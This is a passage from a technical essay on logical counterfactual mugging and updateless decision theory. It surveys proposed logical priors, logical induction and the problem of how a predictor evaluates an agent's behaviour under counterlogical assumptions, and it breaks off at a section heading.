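The theories that excuse Savage's bettor also support the first step of Slepnev's argument in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. When the AI writes P, the program that will face Omega, it can coherently assign probability one half to the digit being odd and one half to it being even. But once P has calculated that the digit is even, its probability for an odd digit must be zero on Hacking's and Pettigrew's accounts.

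A P that pays is hard to exploit with ordinary bets, even if its probabilities seem incoherent. Suppose that in its prior, calculations of the digit always agree with the digit. If P calculates an even digit and someone then offers it a bet on "odd", the policy of accepting after an even answer has no effect in the odd-digit worlds, because the answer there would have been odd. P therefore declines, as an updateful agent would. A bookmaker can exploit P only if the prior contains worlds like those above, where r is less than one.

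The objection is stronger when applied to the payment itself. According to Pettigrew, choosing an option is irrational if another is better in every world one has not ruled out. After the calculation, refusing Omega is better by $100 in all of them. But the same is true after an ordinary coin lands tails, since the agent has seen the coin and ruled out heads. By this standard, nobody should pay in either game. An updateless agent rejects the standard in both games because it judges a policy by the worlds it had not ruled out when its prior was fixed, and paying is better in some of those.

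So Hacking's approach doesn't support paying when the outcome depends on a coin but refusing when it depends on a digit. Anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently needs a further reason, such as Nesov's claim that an agent learns from mathematics which worlds there are.

The arguments for updating do not settle the matter either. Peter M. Brown proved that, judged by their present probabilities, people can expect to make the best later decisions if they plan to conditionalize on the evidence they receive. His theorem and Good's both assume that an act's value depends only on the act and the world. The mugging violates that assumption, because Omega's payment in one world depends on what the agent would do in another.

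#### Whether caring about the world helps

Reading the prior as a caring measure answers the objection that the agent's beliefs are incoherent. The agent can be certain that the digit is even, as Pettigrew requires, and still give the odd-digit world a weight of one half in its values, because his requirement applies only to beliefs. Similarly, people can accept a proof and still wish that the theorem had turned out otherwise.

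Explosion is a problem on either reading. If every statement about money is true in a world, the agent has no definite outcome there to care about. The agent still needs impossible worlds with definite contents, and has to choose those contents.

There may be a way to avoid this for the mugging alone. Nesov's Omega decides whether to pay by running an altered copy of the agent's program, and the result is a fact of ordinary mathematics. The agent can use it to calculate how much Omega would pay under each policy without describing the rest of a world where the digit is odd. But this calculation gives only the $10,000, not the weight of one half by which the agent multiplies it.

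Before the calculation, the agent's probability of one half reflected its ignorance. If it keeps one half afterwards as a measure of how much it cares about the odd-digit world, it needs a reason to care that much. If the reason is that one half was its earlier estimate, the caring measure is just the old probability, and this does not explain why a refuted estimate should still guide action. Dai's paperclip maximizer may not have an earlier estimate to copy. If the weight instead comes from the agent's values alone, it need not be one half. At these stakes, an agent that cares less than about 1% as much about the odd-digit world as about the actual one will refuse to pay.

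## Attempts to construct a prior over false mathematics

An updateless agent that pays in logical counterfactual mugging needs a way to determine what is true in impossible worlds and how much weight to give them. Since 2013, several people have proposed algorithms that might do both.

Any prior that a program can compute will be wrong about some mathematics. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a theory of probability in science. Its language should be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, which ideally means that a program can compute them. These conditions conflict. Suppose a prior follows the usual rules of probability and gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of one. The true statements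 would then be exactly those with probability one, so a formula of arithmetic that defined the prior would also define truth, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula can exist.

Mercier and colleagues then require only that the prior be certain of whatever the axioms prove. A formula can define some priors of this kind, but no program can compute them. So an agent with a computable prior has to doubt some theorem or break the rules of probability, but this result doesn't determine which theorems it should doubt.

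### Adding axioms while no short contradiction appears

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes three attempts from September 2013, most of them by Slepnev and Paul Christiano. They started from a method that Christiano and Benja Fallenstein had found for spreading probability over consistent theories. The method begins with an empty theory and goes through every possible axiom in turn. If the theory doesn't already prove or refute an axiom, the method adds either the axiom or its negation at random. A theory built this way can't contain both the axioms of arithmetic and a false statement about a digit of pi, because the axioms refute the statement.

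The workshop therefore tried a looser test, which a theory would pass if it had no *short* proof of a contradiction.

This method can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 1,000 steps. The theory so far is T, the next axiom is A, and contradictions follow from T and A in 700 steps and from T and not-A in another 700. The method can then add neither A nor not-A. Joining the two refutations shows that T was already contradictory, but the combined proof takes about 1,400 steps, so T passed the test. This couldn't happen with the original test, which would have ruled out T earlier. The participants considered going back to adjust the probabilities of earlier choices, but dropped the idea because they could not then guarantee that the probability of each statement would converge.

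### Scoring theories by how consistent they are

The next attempt was to grade complete theories. A complete theory contains each statement or its negation. To be consistent, it must satisfy countless small constraints. For example, if it contains A and "A implies B", it must contain B. The method picks a constraint at random from a fixed distribution, and a theory's quality is the probability that it satisfies that constraint. Consistent theories have a quality of 1. A theory that violates only one constraint, which is picked with probability one in a million, has a quality of 0.999999. A statement's quality is that of the best theory containing it.

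Omega also has to know what the agent would do if the digit were different. The natural definition is that A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A alone.

Under this definition, a theory can counterfactually imply both B and not-B. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, can neither prove nor refute Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, so adding either Con(PA) or its negation to PA gives a consistent theory. Both theories have a quality of 1, so PA counterfactually implies both that it is consistent and that it isn't. In the mugging, Omega could likewise conclude both that the agent would pay and that it would refuse, whenever the best theories containing each answer tie in quality.

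### Natural and spurious proofs

An agent that relies on proofs has a similar problem with its own actions. Let A be the agent's program and U a program that contains A and outputs the resulting utility. The agent can output 1 to take a $20 note or 2 to take a $10 note, and it looks for proofs of statements such as "if A outputs 1, then U outputs 20". One proof of this statement follows the rules of the game, and Slepnev calls such a proof "natural".

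Suppose the agent will in fact output 2. A different proof could start by simulating the whole agent, which shows that it outputs 2 and that "A outputs 1" is therefore false. A false statement implies anything, so it is a theorem that if A outputs 1, U outputs −1,000. This proof is valid but spurious, and an agent that trusted it would forgo the $20.

Natural proofs don't have to simulate the agent, so they should usually be shorter than spurious ones. Slepnev proposes generating proofs at random, with short ones more likely, and discarding the invalid ones. The probability that outputting 1 leads to $20 is then the share of proofs reaching $20 among the remaining proofs that show some result of outputting 1. Suppose the chance of drawing a proof halves with each extra bit of length. A natural proof is then 1,024 times as likely to be drawn as a spurious one that is 10 bits longer. With one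 such spurious proof, $20 gets a probability of 99.9%, and with a hundred, it gets 91%.

### Drawing proofs from inconsistent theories

The method still works on an inconsistent theory, because such a theory also has proofs. Every statement has a proof in an inconsistent theory, but a proof that exploits the contradiction must first derive it. If that derivation takes thousands of steps, random draws will rarely produce such a proof.

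The workshop's final proposal therefore has the agent put weights on a list of theories, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these is inconsistent, and the agent may not know which. It also borrows an idea from Dai, who had suggested that an agent should choose which program to run next, instead of choosing what to output. For each candidate program B, the agent repeatedly picks a theory by weight, draws a random valid proof in it, and calculates

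P(U() = u | A runs B) = P(the proof shows "if A runs B, then U() = u") / P(the proof shows "if A runs B, then U() = something")

The algorithm then runs the program with the highest expected utility and returns the result. Slepnev called it UDT1.5 rather than giving it a whole version number, because it might turn out to be wrong.

He says that UDT1.5, given a suitable prior, pays in the mugging but calculates the digit before taking a straight bet on it. We can check this for the 10,000th digit, which is 8, with equal weights on two theories, Even (PA plus "the digit is even") and Odd (PA plus "the digit is odd"). Omega tests a program by altering the result of its calculation, as in Nesov's version.

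| Game | Program | Result in Even | Result in Odd | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight bet | Accept | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Straight bet | Calculate, accept only if odd | $0 | +$10,000 | $5,000 |
| Mugging | Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Mugging | Calculate, pay only if odd | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Refusing is worth nothing in either game. The agent chooses a program rather than an output, so it can calculate first, which is worth $50 more than accepting without calculating.

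The $10,000 in the second row needs some care, because Odd has two kinds of proof about what the calculating program does. One kind uses a general theorem that the program calculates digits correctly, so given the assumption that the digit is odd, the program gets an odd answer and bets. The other kind works through the arithmetic, gets 8, and concludes that the program declines. Calculating first is worthwhile only if r, the share of the weight on proofs of the first kind, is again above 0.99. For the 10,000th digit, working through the arithmetic takes so long that r should be very close to 1. UDT1.5 then calculates, finds an 8 and declines, as Slepnev wants.

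If the digit is easy to calculate, however, working it out might take less space than proving the general theorem, and r would then be low. If Odd still had half the weight, the agent would take the bet and lose $100 without checking the digit, which would have taken only a moment. So a suitable prior must give little weight to theories whose contradictions are easy to find.

The formula has a different weakness in the mugging. It pools the proofs from both theories before it takes shares, so a theory with a shorter proof of the result counts for more than its weight. A proof in Even only has to include the steps for Omega's request to get to −$100, while a proof in Odd also has to include the steps for Omega's prediction. Suppose there is one proof in each theory and the one in Odd is 7 bits longer, about a single character of text. The proof in Odd then comes up 1/128 as often, so the agent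 values paying at about −$22 and refuses.

One could repair this by first taking shares within each theory and then averaging across theories by weight. Paying would again be worth $4,950, however long the proofs were. The choice of theories and weights would still be open. Slepnev suggested only that an agent might inherit its logical prior from creators who couldn't do the calculations. He was unsure whether an agent should have one set of weights for theories and another for possible universes, or a single kind of uncertainty covering both.

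*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* describes a construction by Christiano that needs less computation. It takes a limited set of sentences and gives shorter ones higher scores. It then looks for the probabilities closest to these scores that pass a weak consistency test, which a program can run quickly on pairs of sentences. For example, a sentence and its double negation must have the same probability. The test is too weak to detect a long refutation, so a false statement about a digit could keep a positive probability. But that probability would depend on the notation. If "odd" took a few more symbols to define than "even", that alone would make an odd digit start out less likely.

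### Steering an agent with true theorems

If an agent revises its prior as it proves theorems, the order in which it meets them can matter. Suppose it assigns probability one half to "the digit is odd" and, independently, one half to a theorem X that it has not yet proved. A proof of "the digit is odd or X" rules out the cases where both are false, which raises the probability of an odd digit to 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. A proof of "the digit is even or Y", where Y is another theorem that the agent had at one half, brings it back down to one half. Seven theorems of this second form in a row would cut it to 1/129, or about 0.8%. All of these theorems are true and none is evidence about the digit, but an agent whose prior gave an odd digit so little weight would refuse to pay at Nesov's stakes.

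*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) calls an agent trollable if someone can drive its beliefs up and down in this way as far and as often as they like. Demski had shown that every computable prior is trollable if the agent simply conditions on the theorems it learns. Conditioning instead on the fact that a theorem is provable doesn't help. Sam Eisenstat found a prior and a way of updating it that avoid the problem.

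Eisenstat's construction draws sentences one after another from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a nonzero probability, and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. A sentence's prior probability is the chance that it appears somewhere in the resulting sequence. Demski had already proposed a prior of this kind, but Eisenstat also treated the sequence as the order in which the agent learns things. When the agent sees its fifth theorem, it conditions on that theorem being the fifth sentence in the sequence, not just on the theorem being true.

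This limits how far a troll can move the agent's probabilities in either direction. Until something settles the digit, the next sentence in the sequence could always be "the digit is odd", so the probability of that statement can't fall below μ("the digit is odd"). The next sentence could also be the negation, so the probability can't rise above 1 − μ("the digit is not odd"). The agent's probabilities also converge to a limit that depends only on which sentences the agent eventually learns, not on their order. A program can calculate the prior to any accuracy in finite time, though that time could be very long.

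The floor may be too low to protect the agent in the mugging. The values of μ for all sentences add up to one, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a floor above the roughly 1% needed for the agent to pay. For every other sentence, the theorem doesn't rule out that a well-chosen series of proofs could change the agent's decision.

Once the agent has proved that the digit is even, an odd digit has a probability of zero. To keep giving it weight, an updateless agent would have to use a prior from before that proof. The earliest prior, from before the agent learned anything, is a poor choice because it doesn't connect "the digit is odd" with "a calculation of the digit comes out odd", which are separate sentences in propositional logic. Suppose each has a probability of one half, independently of the other. In the straight bet, calculating first and accepting only after an odd answer is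 worth 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475, while accepting without calculating is worth $4,950. The agent would therefore skip the calculation, because under this prior the result isn't evidence about the digit.

### Logical induction

The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues learns connections like this one without having to prove each instance. It treats each mathematical statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the inductor's probability for the statement on that day.

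A separate program, the deductive process, publishes more theorems every day. On day n it might publish every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Traders are programs that buy and sell in response to the prices. Each trader's running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a world as an assignment of true and false to statements that obeys the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. They value a trader's holdings in every such world. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount in any of these worlds, while its possible gains grow without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

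Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day risks some money until the theorem appears, then makes 50 cents a day forever, so the market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If "A or B" is a theorem, and A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, ten shares of each together cost $5 and must be worth at least $10.

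The criterion is a weaker form of the rule against Dutch books. Yuan points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) that the original rule is too strict for a reasoner who is not logically omniscient. A logical inductor can lose money to someone who knows a digit of pi that it hasn't worked out, but it can't lose an unlimited amount to an efficient strategy that takes only limited risks.

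#### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give a program and prove that it meets the criterion. The program goes through a list of all the efficient traders, adding one a day, and combines them into a single trading firm. The firm includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, and scales down each copy's trades so that the copy can never lose more than its budget. It gives less weight to traders further down the list and to copies with larger budgets. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

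On day n, the algorithm then searches for prices at which the firm's trades would gain at most 1/2^n dollars in any world. Over all days these gains add up to less than $1, so neither the firm nor any trader in it exploits the market.

Such prices exist only because traders have to react to prices smoothly. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so everyone should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly at 50 cents, they would all be buying or all be selling at every price. A trader that has to shift gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to all the sentences at once.

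#### What happens to a false statement

Suppose the deductive process has refuted "the 10,000th digit is odd", but the price stays at 5 cents. A trader can sell a share every day and keep the 5 cents, since the share is worthless in every remaining world. Its profits would grow without limit, so the price of any refutable statement must go to zero.

Until a sentence is refuted, its seller might have to pay out $1 in some worlds, so selling is risky and the price can be positive. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits, the price on day n of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If it stayed lower, a trader could profit by buying repeatedly, since about one purchase in ten would pay out. By the same reasoning, the price of "the nth digit is odd" approaches 50 cents. An early day's prices are therefore a candidate for a logical prior.

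One advantage of logical inductors over the other constructions is that they learn to disbelieve a whole series of false statements if an efficient program can list them, often long before they see the refutations. For example, the probability an inductor assigns on day n to "the number 2n is odd" approaches zero as n grows, while the probability it assigns to "the nth digit of pi is odd" stays near 50%. This gives Nesov a principled way to distinguish the case of the 10,000th digit from Dai's case of the number 0.

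The same theorem links digits to calculations. "The nth digit is odd but a correct program for the digit prints an even number" is false for every n, so its price on day n also approaches zero as n grows. The calculation then comes out odd in nearly all the worlds that make up the price of an odd digit. An agent needs this link if it is to calculate before taking the straight bet.

#### Why an early day may not work

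All of these results concern what happens as n grows, so they don't constrain the prices for the 10,000th digit on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days without breaking the criterion. For instance, one could set every price on day 23 to zero, and an updateless agent that took its prior from that day would then have no reason to pay for anything.

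The algorithm's own prices aren't arbitrary in quite this way, but they depend on details that nobody would defend as part of good reasoning. The order in which traders are listed determines which ones take part early and how much weight they have. Several sets of prices may satisfy the firm, and the algorithm uses the first one its search finds. Each day, it gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences, so if no trader has yet dealt in "the 10,000th digit is odd" or "the 10,000th digit is even", both have a price of zero.

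An updateless agent also needs to know what else would be true if the digit were odd. It could compare the price of "the digit is odd and Omega pays" with the price of "the digit is odd". Garrabrant and colleagues expect such comparisons to be sensible while a refutation is still far off. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have talked about elliptic curves. Once the proof arrived, the logically correct answer was "anything". Before a market has processed the proof, its prices must allow for both possibilities, and they probably resemble the mathematician's answer. Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved this, and they list the question as open. In the limit, both prices are zero and the comparison is meaningless.

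The logical induction algorithm isn't meant for practical use, and *Logical Induction* (2016) describes its running time as "abysmal". No program can calculate in general how long the algorithm's probabilities will take to become accurate. Even so, *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. Its example is a program that has to judge whether its opponent will cooperate before it has found a proof either way. Such a program needs probabilities that improve as proofs come in, whereas an updateless agent needs to keep some of its earlier probabilities unchanged.

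### Keeping the weight after the proof

That difference separates UDT1.5 from the other two constructions.

| Construction | Weight on an odd digit after the agent proves it even | Computation | What the designer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT1.5 | Unchanged | Random sampling of proofs, to any accuracy | Theories, their weights, how fast the chance of a proof falls with its length |
| Eisenstat's prior | Zero | Finite time for any accuracy | The distribution μ, how many theorems to learn first |
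| Logical inductor | Goes to zero | Computable, extremely slow | Order of traders, deductive process, search order, the day |

UDT1.5 is the only one of the three designed to keep using a refuted theory, but its sampling is not very practical. If the chance of drawing a proof halves with each additional bit of length, a 40-bit proof comes up about once in a trillion draws, and few interesting proofs are that short.

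With Eisenstat's prior or a logical inductor, the agent has to save the probabilities from some early stage and use them later to choose a policy. It has to pick a stage late enough for the prior to connect digits with calculations, but early enough that the relevant digit is still uncertain.

The state of Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductor on a given day is at least easy to store, since it is a finite list of sentences and their prices. But the list covers only the sentences being traded that day. If Omega makes an offer that involves a sentence none of the traders had considered, the agent's prior will give that sentence a price of zero.

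## The view that the predictor's question has no fixed answer

A logical prior determines how much weight an updateless agent gives to a world where the digit is different. Separately, when the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would have done if it had been even, in order to decide whether to hand over the $10,000. Most of the dispute over paying assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would have done. Some people think there is no such fact, or that the answer depends on how Omega is built.

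### An answer that depends on Omega's program

Dai made this objection in 2009, in reply to Nesov's post. Nesov's Omega changes the result of one calculation in the agent's code and runs the altered program. Dai argued that a program's code does not determine what it would do if the 10,001st digit of pi, which is 5, were even. Someone has to choose which parts of the code to change. Dai called Omega's answer "more or less arbitrary" because it depends on the details of Omega's own program.

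An agent that knew those details could exploit them. Suppose it calculates the digit by two unrelated methods and pays only if the results disagree. If Omega alters just one of the calculations, then whenever the digit is odd the results disagree during the test, the altered program pays, and the agent receives $10,000. When the digit really is even, the results agree and the agent keeps its $100. If Omega alters both calculations, they agree during the test too, and the agent gets nothing. With a probability of one half for each parity, the programs are worth:

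| Program | Omega alters one calculation | Omega alters both |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay when asked | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the calculations disagree | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

So an agent would want to rewrite itself one way for the first Omega and another way for the second. Dai concluded that if problems like this count, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent, because some Omega will always give the agent a reason to become a different program.

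One response is to exclude games where Omega alters code. The theorems of Demski and colleagues, for instance, assume that the environment responds to an agent's policy and not to how the agent computes it. But this response is awkward for anyone defending paying. Slepnev argued that a reflectively consistent agent has to write a program that pays in Nesov's game. If reflective consistency doesn't apply to games where Omega alters code, his argument requires a version of the game where Omega doesn't.

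Dai noted that the question does have a fixed answer in some versions of the problem. If the coin is physical, or if Omega only wants to know what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, Omega can run the agent's unaltered code on that input. A reader of Slepnev's post later made the same distinction. If the agent checks an odd digit for itself, there is no fixed answer to what it would have done had it found the digit even, because a working check would have found it odd. Omega could ask what the agent would do if its check malfunctioned, but that is a question about an agent with reason to doubt its own mind.

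The same disagreement came up in a more recent discussion. A defender of paying suggested that Omega could draw a causal graph of the agent's mind, with an arrow from each belief to whatever it affects, and then edit the belief about the digit and everything downstream of it. A skeptic asked for an algorithm that would turn an arbitrary mind into such a graph, and proposed trying it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The defender had not tried to formalize the idea.

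### An agent that might be the altered copy

Dai also suggested that an agent that calculates "even" might be the altered copy inside Omega's test. If so, ordinary probabilities are enough to justify paying.

Suppose the agent gives each parity a probability of one half before it calculates. If the digit is even, the original agent does the calculation and gets "even". If the digit is odd, the copy does the calculation and also gets "even", because Omega has changed the result. An agent facing Omega's request would see "even" in both cases, so the result is no evidence about the digit, and the probability stays at one half. Paying costs $100 if the agent is the original and earns the original $10,000 if the agent is the copy. An agent that cares only about the original's money therefore values paying at $4,950. Even an updateful agent could accept this reasoning, because it doesn't trust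 its own arithmetic and so hasn't refuted either parity.

Dai's first version of UDT assumed that an agent knows its own code, so he would have had to modify that version, and he had not worked out how. Nesov preferred to describe the agent as uncertain about what its code will do, not about which code it has. He pointed out that an agent can have a program's code without knowing how the program will behave.

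Dai's reading applies only if Omega runs a copy of the agent and the agent cannot tell whether it is the copy or the original. If Omega predicts the agent by proving a theorem about it, there is no copy. The program with two methods can tell which it is when Omega alters only one calculation, and it then has no reason to pay if it is the original.

### Conditionals about impossible situations

"If the digit were even, the agent would pay" is a counterlogical, which philosophers usually call a counterpossible, when the digit is odd. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the closest possible worlds where A is true, meaning those most similar to the actual world. A common requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, is that every world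 is the unique closest world to itself. So if the digit is even, whether the agent would pay depends only on what it actually does.

If the digit is odd, no possible world has an even one. Under the standard theory, every conditional that begins "if the digit were even" is therefore true, including both the one that says the agent would pay and the one that says the agent would refuse. The theory thus gives Omega no usable answer when the digit is odd and Omega has to make a prediction. It does give a usable answer when the digit is even, but then Omega only has to ask for the money.

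Many people find this result hard to accept. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Most researchers doubt that P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. We can describe how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, and the description would still seem right after someone proved that P ≠ NP. But in purely formal terms, the description would be no better than any other, because a falsehood implies everything.

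Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997 that the theory should include impossible worlds, so that some counterlogicals are true and others false. Franz Berto and Mark Jago developed the approach in their book *Impossible Worlds* (2019). One of Nolan's examples concerns Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, an impossible geometrical construction. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared, and it seems false that they would have cared.

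Omega's question can have a single answer if we allow impossible worlds, but we still have to specify which of them are closest to ours. Take an agent that calculates the digit and pays only if the result is odd. In one impossible world, the digit is even and every calculation of it comes out even, so the agent refuses to pay. In another, the digit is even but calculations of it still come out odd, so the agent pays. The first world keeps the link between the digit and calculations of it, while the second keeps what the calculators actually show. Nolan suggested that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, but this doesn't help rank the two impossible worlds.

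The agent also has a ranking problem. If the digit is 8, the $10,000 is what Omega would have paid if the digit had been odd, and in that case Omega would have asked what the agent would do if it were even. According to one analysis on LessWrong, the agent has to imagine the odd digit without relying on Omega's code, since for all it knows Omega would not exist if the digit were odd. It then has to imagine Omega imagining an even digit. The $4,950 calculation works only if this second change leads back to the actual world, because otherwise Omega is predicting a different agent.

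There may be no correct ranking. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares the search for one with the history of probability. People could work out the axioms of probability without first agreeing on which beliefs are correct, and a theory of counterfactuals might likewise allow many answers and rule out only incoherent ones. The most permissive version he describes has one basic axiom: if C would be true given B, and B is true, then C must be true. When B is one of an agent's own acts, the agent can test such a belief by making B true. But nobody can make an odd digit even, so nobody can use the axiom to test Omega's belief about that case.

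Demski thinks the permissive version allows too much. If an agent's expectations about what would happen given an act differ from its expectations conditional on the act, he can construct a set of bets that makes the agent lose money. He also says that none of the proposals he considers deals with counterfactual mugging. If a subjective theory is right, though, Omega's answer is just Omega's opinion, and an agent that wants the $10,000 has to find out what Omega believes. Dai came to a similar view in 2009.

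### Graphs and proofs

UDT has a version of this problem even without a predictor. A deterministic program gives one particular output, so asking what would happen if it gave another means asking about a logical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways of making this question precise, and neither works in general.

#### Changing a node in a graph

The first uses a graph with a node for each algorithm. Two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In an ordinary causal graph, the two acts are separate, so the agent can change its own act without changing the other's. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. In the "logical graph", a single node for their shared algorithm determines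 both acts. Setting that node to "cooperate" gives 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

Nobody has a general method for drawing such graphs. The method would have to recognize the same algorithm when it is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It would also have to handle an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Even given the graph, there is no rule for how a change to one algorithm affects others that only correlate with it. Omega has the same difficulty when it sets the digit to "even" and must decide what else in the agent should change.

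*Operationalizing FDT* is a newer attempt at the graph approach. It defines a "logical do-operator" for functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. In its example, Omega rescues a hitchhiker only if it predicts that the hitchhiker will pay afterwards. Setting the node "Does my algorithm pay?" to "yes" gives a total of 999, which is 1,000 for the rescue minus 1 for the payment. The operator must be given a logical causal graph, so Omega would still need a graph that shows which parts of the agent depend on the digit.

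#### Searching for proofs

In the second approach, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that some act would lead to that outcome, and it takes the first act for which it finds a proof. In the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either act leads to 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2 and cooperates. No real computer could run this search, because it has to establish that certain proofs do not exist. But Soares and Fallenstein want a definition of a good choice rather than a practical program.

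The search fails when it evaluates some other programs. Suppose a program can output High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always outputs Low. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so PA also proves that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3. Slepnev was troubled by this kind of spurious proof. If the search checks Med before High, it names Med as the best act.

A program that runs this search on itself avoids the problem if PA is consistent. If PA proved that the program would not take some act, it would also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. The program would then take either that act, which contradicts the proof, or another act that really leads to the best outcome.

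Omega does not have this protection, because it is evaluating someone else's program on an assumption about the digit that PA refutes. PA refutes the claim that the 10,001st digit is even, so it proves both that the agent pays if the digit is even and that the agent refuses if the digit is even. Omega's decision would depend on which proof it found first. Soares and Fallenstein leave open whether there is a satisfactory general method for answering such questions, or whether the questions are meaningful at all.

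### Two inductors that behave alike

Alex Appel's *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes how Omega's test could treat two agents differently even though they behave the same way. In Appel's game with stakes of $2 and $1, the agent already knows the binary digit when it chooses its policy. If the digit is 1, the agent adopts the policy of paying on a 0, and otherwise it does not.

The agent knows the digit because it uses a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor given no theorems. Appel conditions it on the opening binary digits of pi. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why a powerful inductor can then predict the later digits. A short program can print the digits of pi. A string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer program, so the inductor gives it less weight. If describing the departure takes 40 extra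 bits, and each bit halves the weight, the string gets about a trillionth of the weight of pi.

The post on the failed attempt treats this as a defect in the method. The method was meant to produce an agent that could reason about both values of a digit, but a universal inductor turned out to be uncertain about which theory is true but not about the results of calculations. Appel considers the same fact an advantage because it lets the agent avoid every loss.

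A commenter objected that the inductor would not know a digit too distant to calculate efficiently, and that logical counterfactual mugging was always meant to be about facts the agent can't work out in advance. Appel's argument uses the probabilities the inductor approaches given unlimited time to compute, so it applies to an agent that knows the digit before choosing a policy, but not to the AI in Slepnev's argument, which doesn't know the digit.

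Omega could try to stop Appel's agent from winning by altering the inductor's traders. Suppose two inductors both give a high probability to the true digit, 1. In the first, most of the money belongs to traders that calculate the digit in an obscured form Omega doesn't recognize. In the second, it belongs to traders that Omega recognizes and can alter. When Omega tests what each agent would do if the digit were 0, the first inductor still gives a high probability to 1, so its agent adopts the policy of paying. The second now gives a high probability to 0, so its agent refuses. Omega rewards only the first agent, although both have the same beliefs about the digit and would act alike in the real world.

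Appel considers this unfair because Omega rewards the way an agent thinks instead of what it does. To make the test fair, Omega would have to alter every trader, and with them most of mathematics. For some agents, the question may make no sense. If an agent chooses its policy using singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, it is hard to say what the agent would choose if matrices had no such decomposition.

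Appel concludes that logical updatelessness has more to do with controlling the computation a predictor runs than with caring about impossible worlds. If the agent's choice affects the result of Omega's test, it has an ordinary reason to choose the policy that gets it paid. But if Omega replaces the agent's beliefs with ones it would never have, the agent may have no influence over the result. Appel compares this to a simulation of you that believes the moon is about to crash into the Earth, whose actions you probably can't control.

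This supports Dai's original complaint about Omegas that alter programs. Whether it undermines the case for paying depends on whether Omega could make its prediction another way.

### Choosing the shorter proof

In one proposal from the discussion of Slepnev's 2012 post, Omega looks for the shortest proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and believes the statement with the shorter proof. A spurious proof has to refute "the digit is even" first, which takes a long calculation. Suppose the refutation takes 5,000 steps and a direct proof that the agent pays takes 300. Omega then predicts that the agent would pay, even though PA also proves that it would refuse.

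Omega doesn't have to find the right part of the agent's code to do this. If a short general proof shows that the agent calculates digits correctly, Omega can assume that the digit is even and quickly conclude that the agent's calculation comes out even. The same goes for any other calculator, inside the agent or outside it. The program that compares two methods gains nothing against this Omega if both methods have short proofs of correctness, because Omega concludes that the results would agree and that the program would refuse.

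Slepnev later used a stricter version that counts a proof only if it is much shorter than the shortest refutation of the claim about the digit. This guarantees at most one answer. Suppose the shortest refutation takes 5,000 steps. There can't be both a 300-step proof that the agent pays and a 400-step proof that it refuses, because joining them would refute the claim in about 700 steps.

The rule gives no answer when the digit is easy to calculate. If refuting "the digit is even" takes 50 steps, a spurious proof of either conclusion takes only slightly more, which is far shorter than the 300-step proof. One commenter asked why an agent should lose its reward just because the digit has a short proof. The rule can therefore answer Omega's question about a distant digit, if the agent is simple enough, but not Dai's question about whether 0 is odd. It is also unlikely to help with Appel's inductors.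 Simulating one takes far longer than calculating the digit, so Omega would need a short proof of what the inductor does without simulating it.

#### A short proof of the wrong consequence

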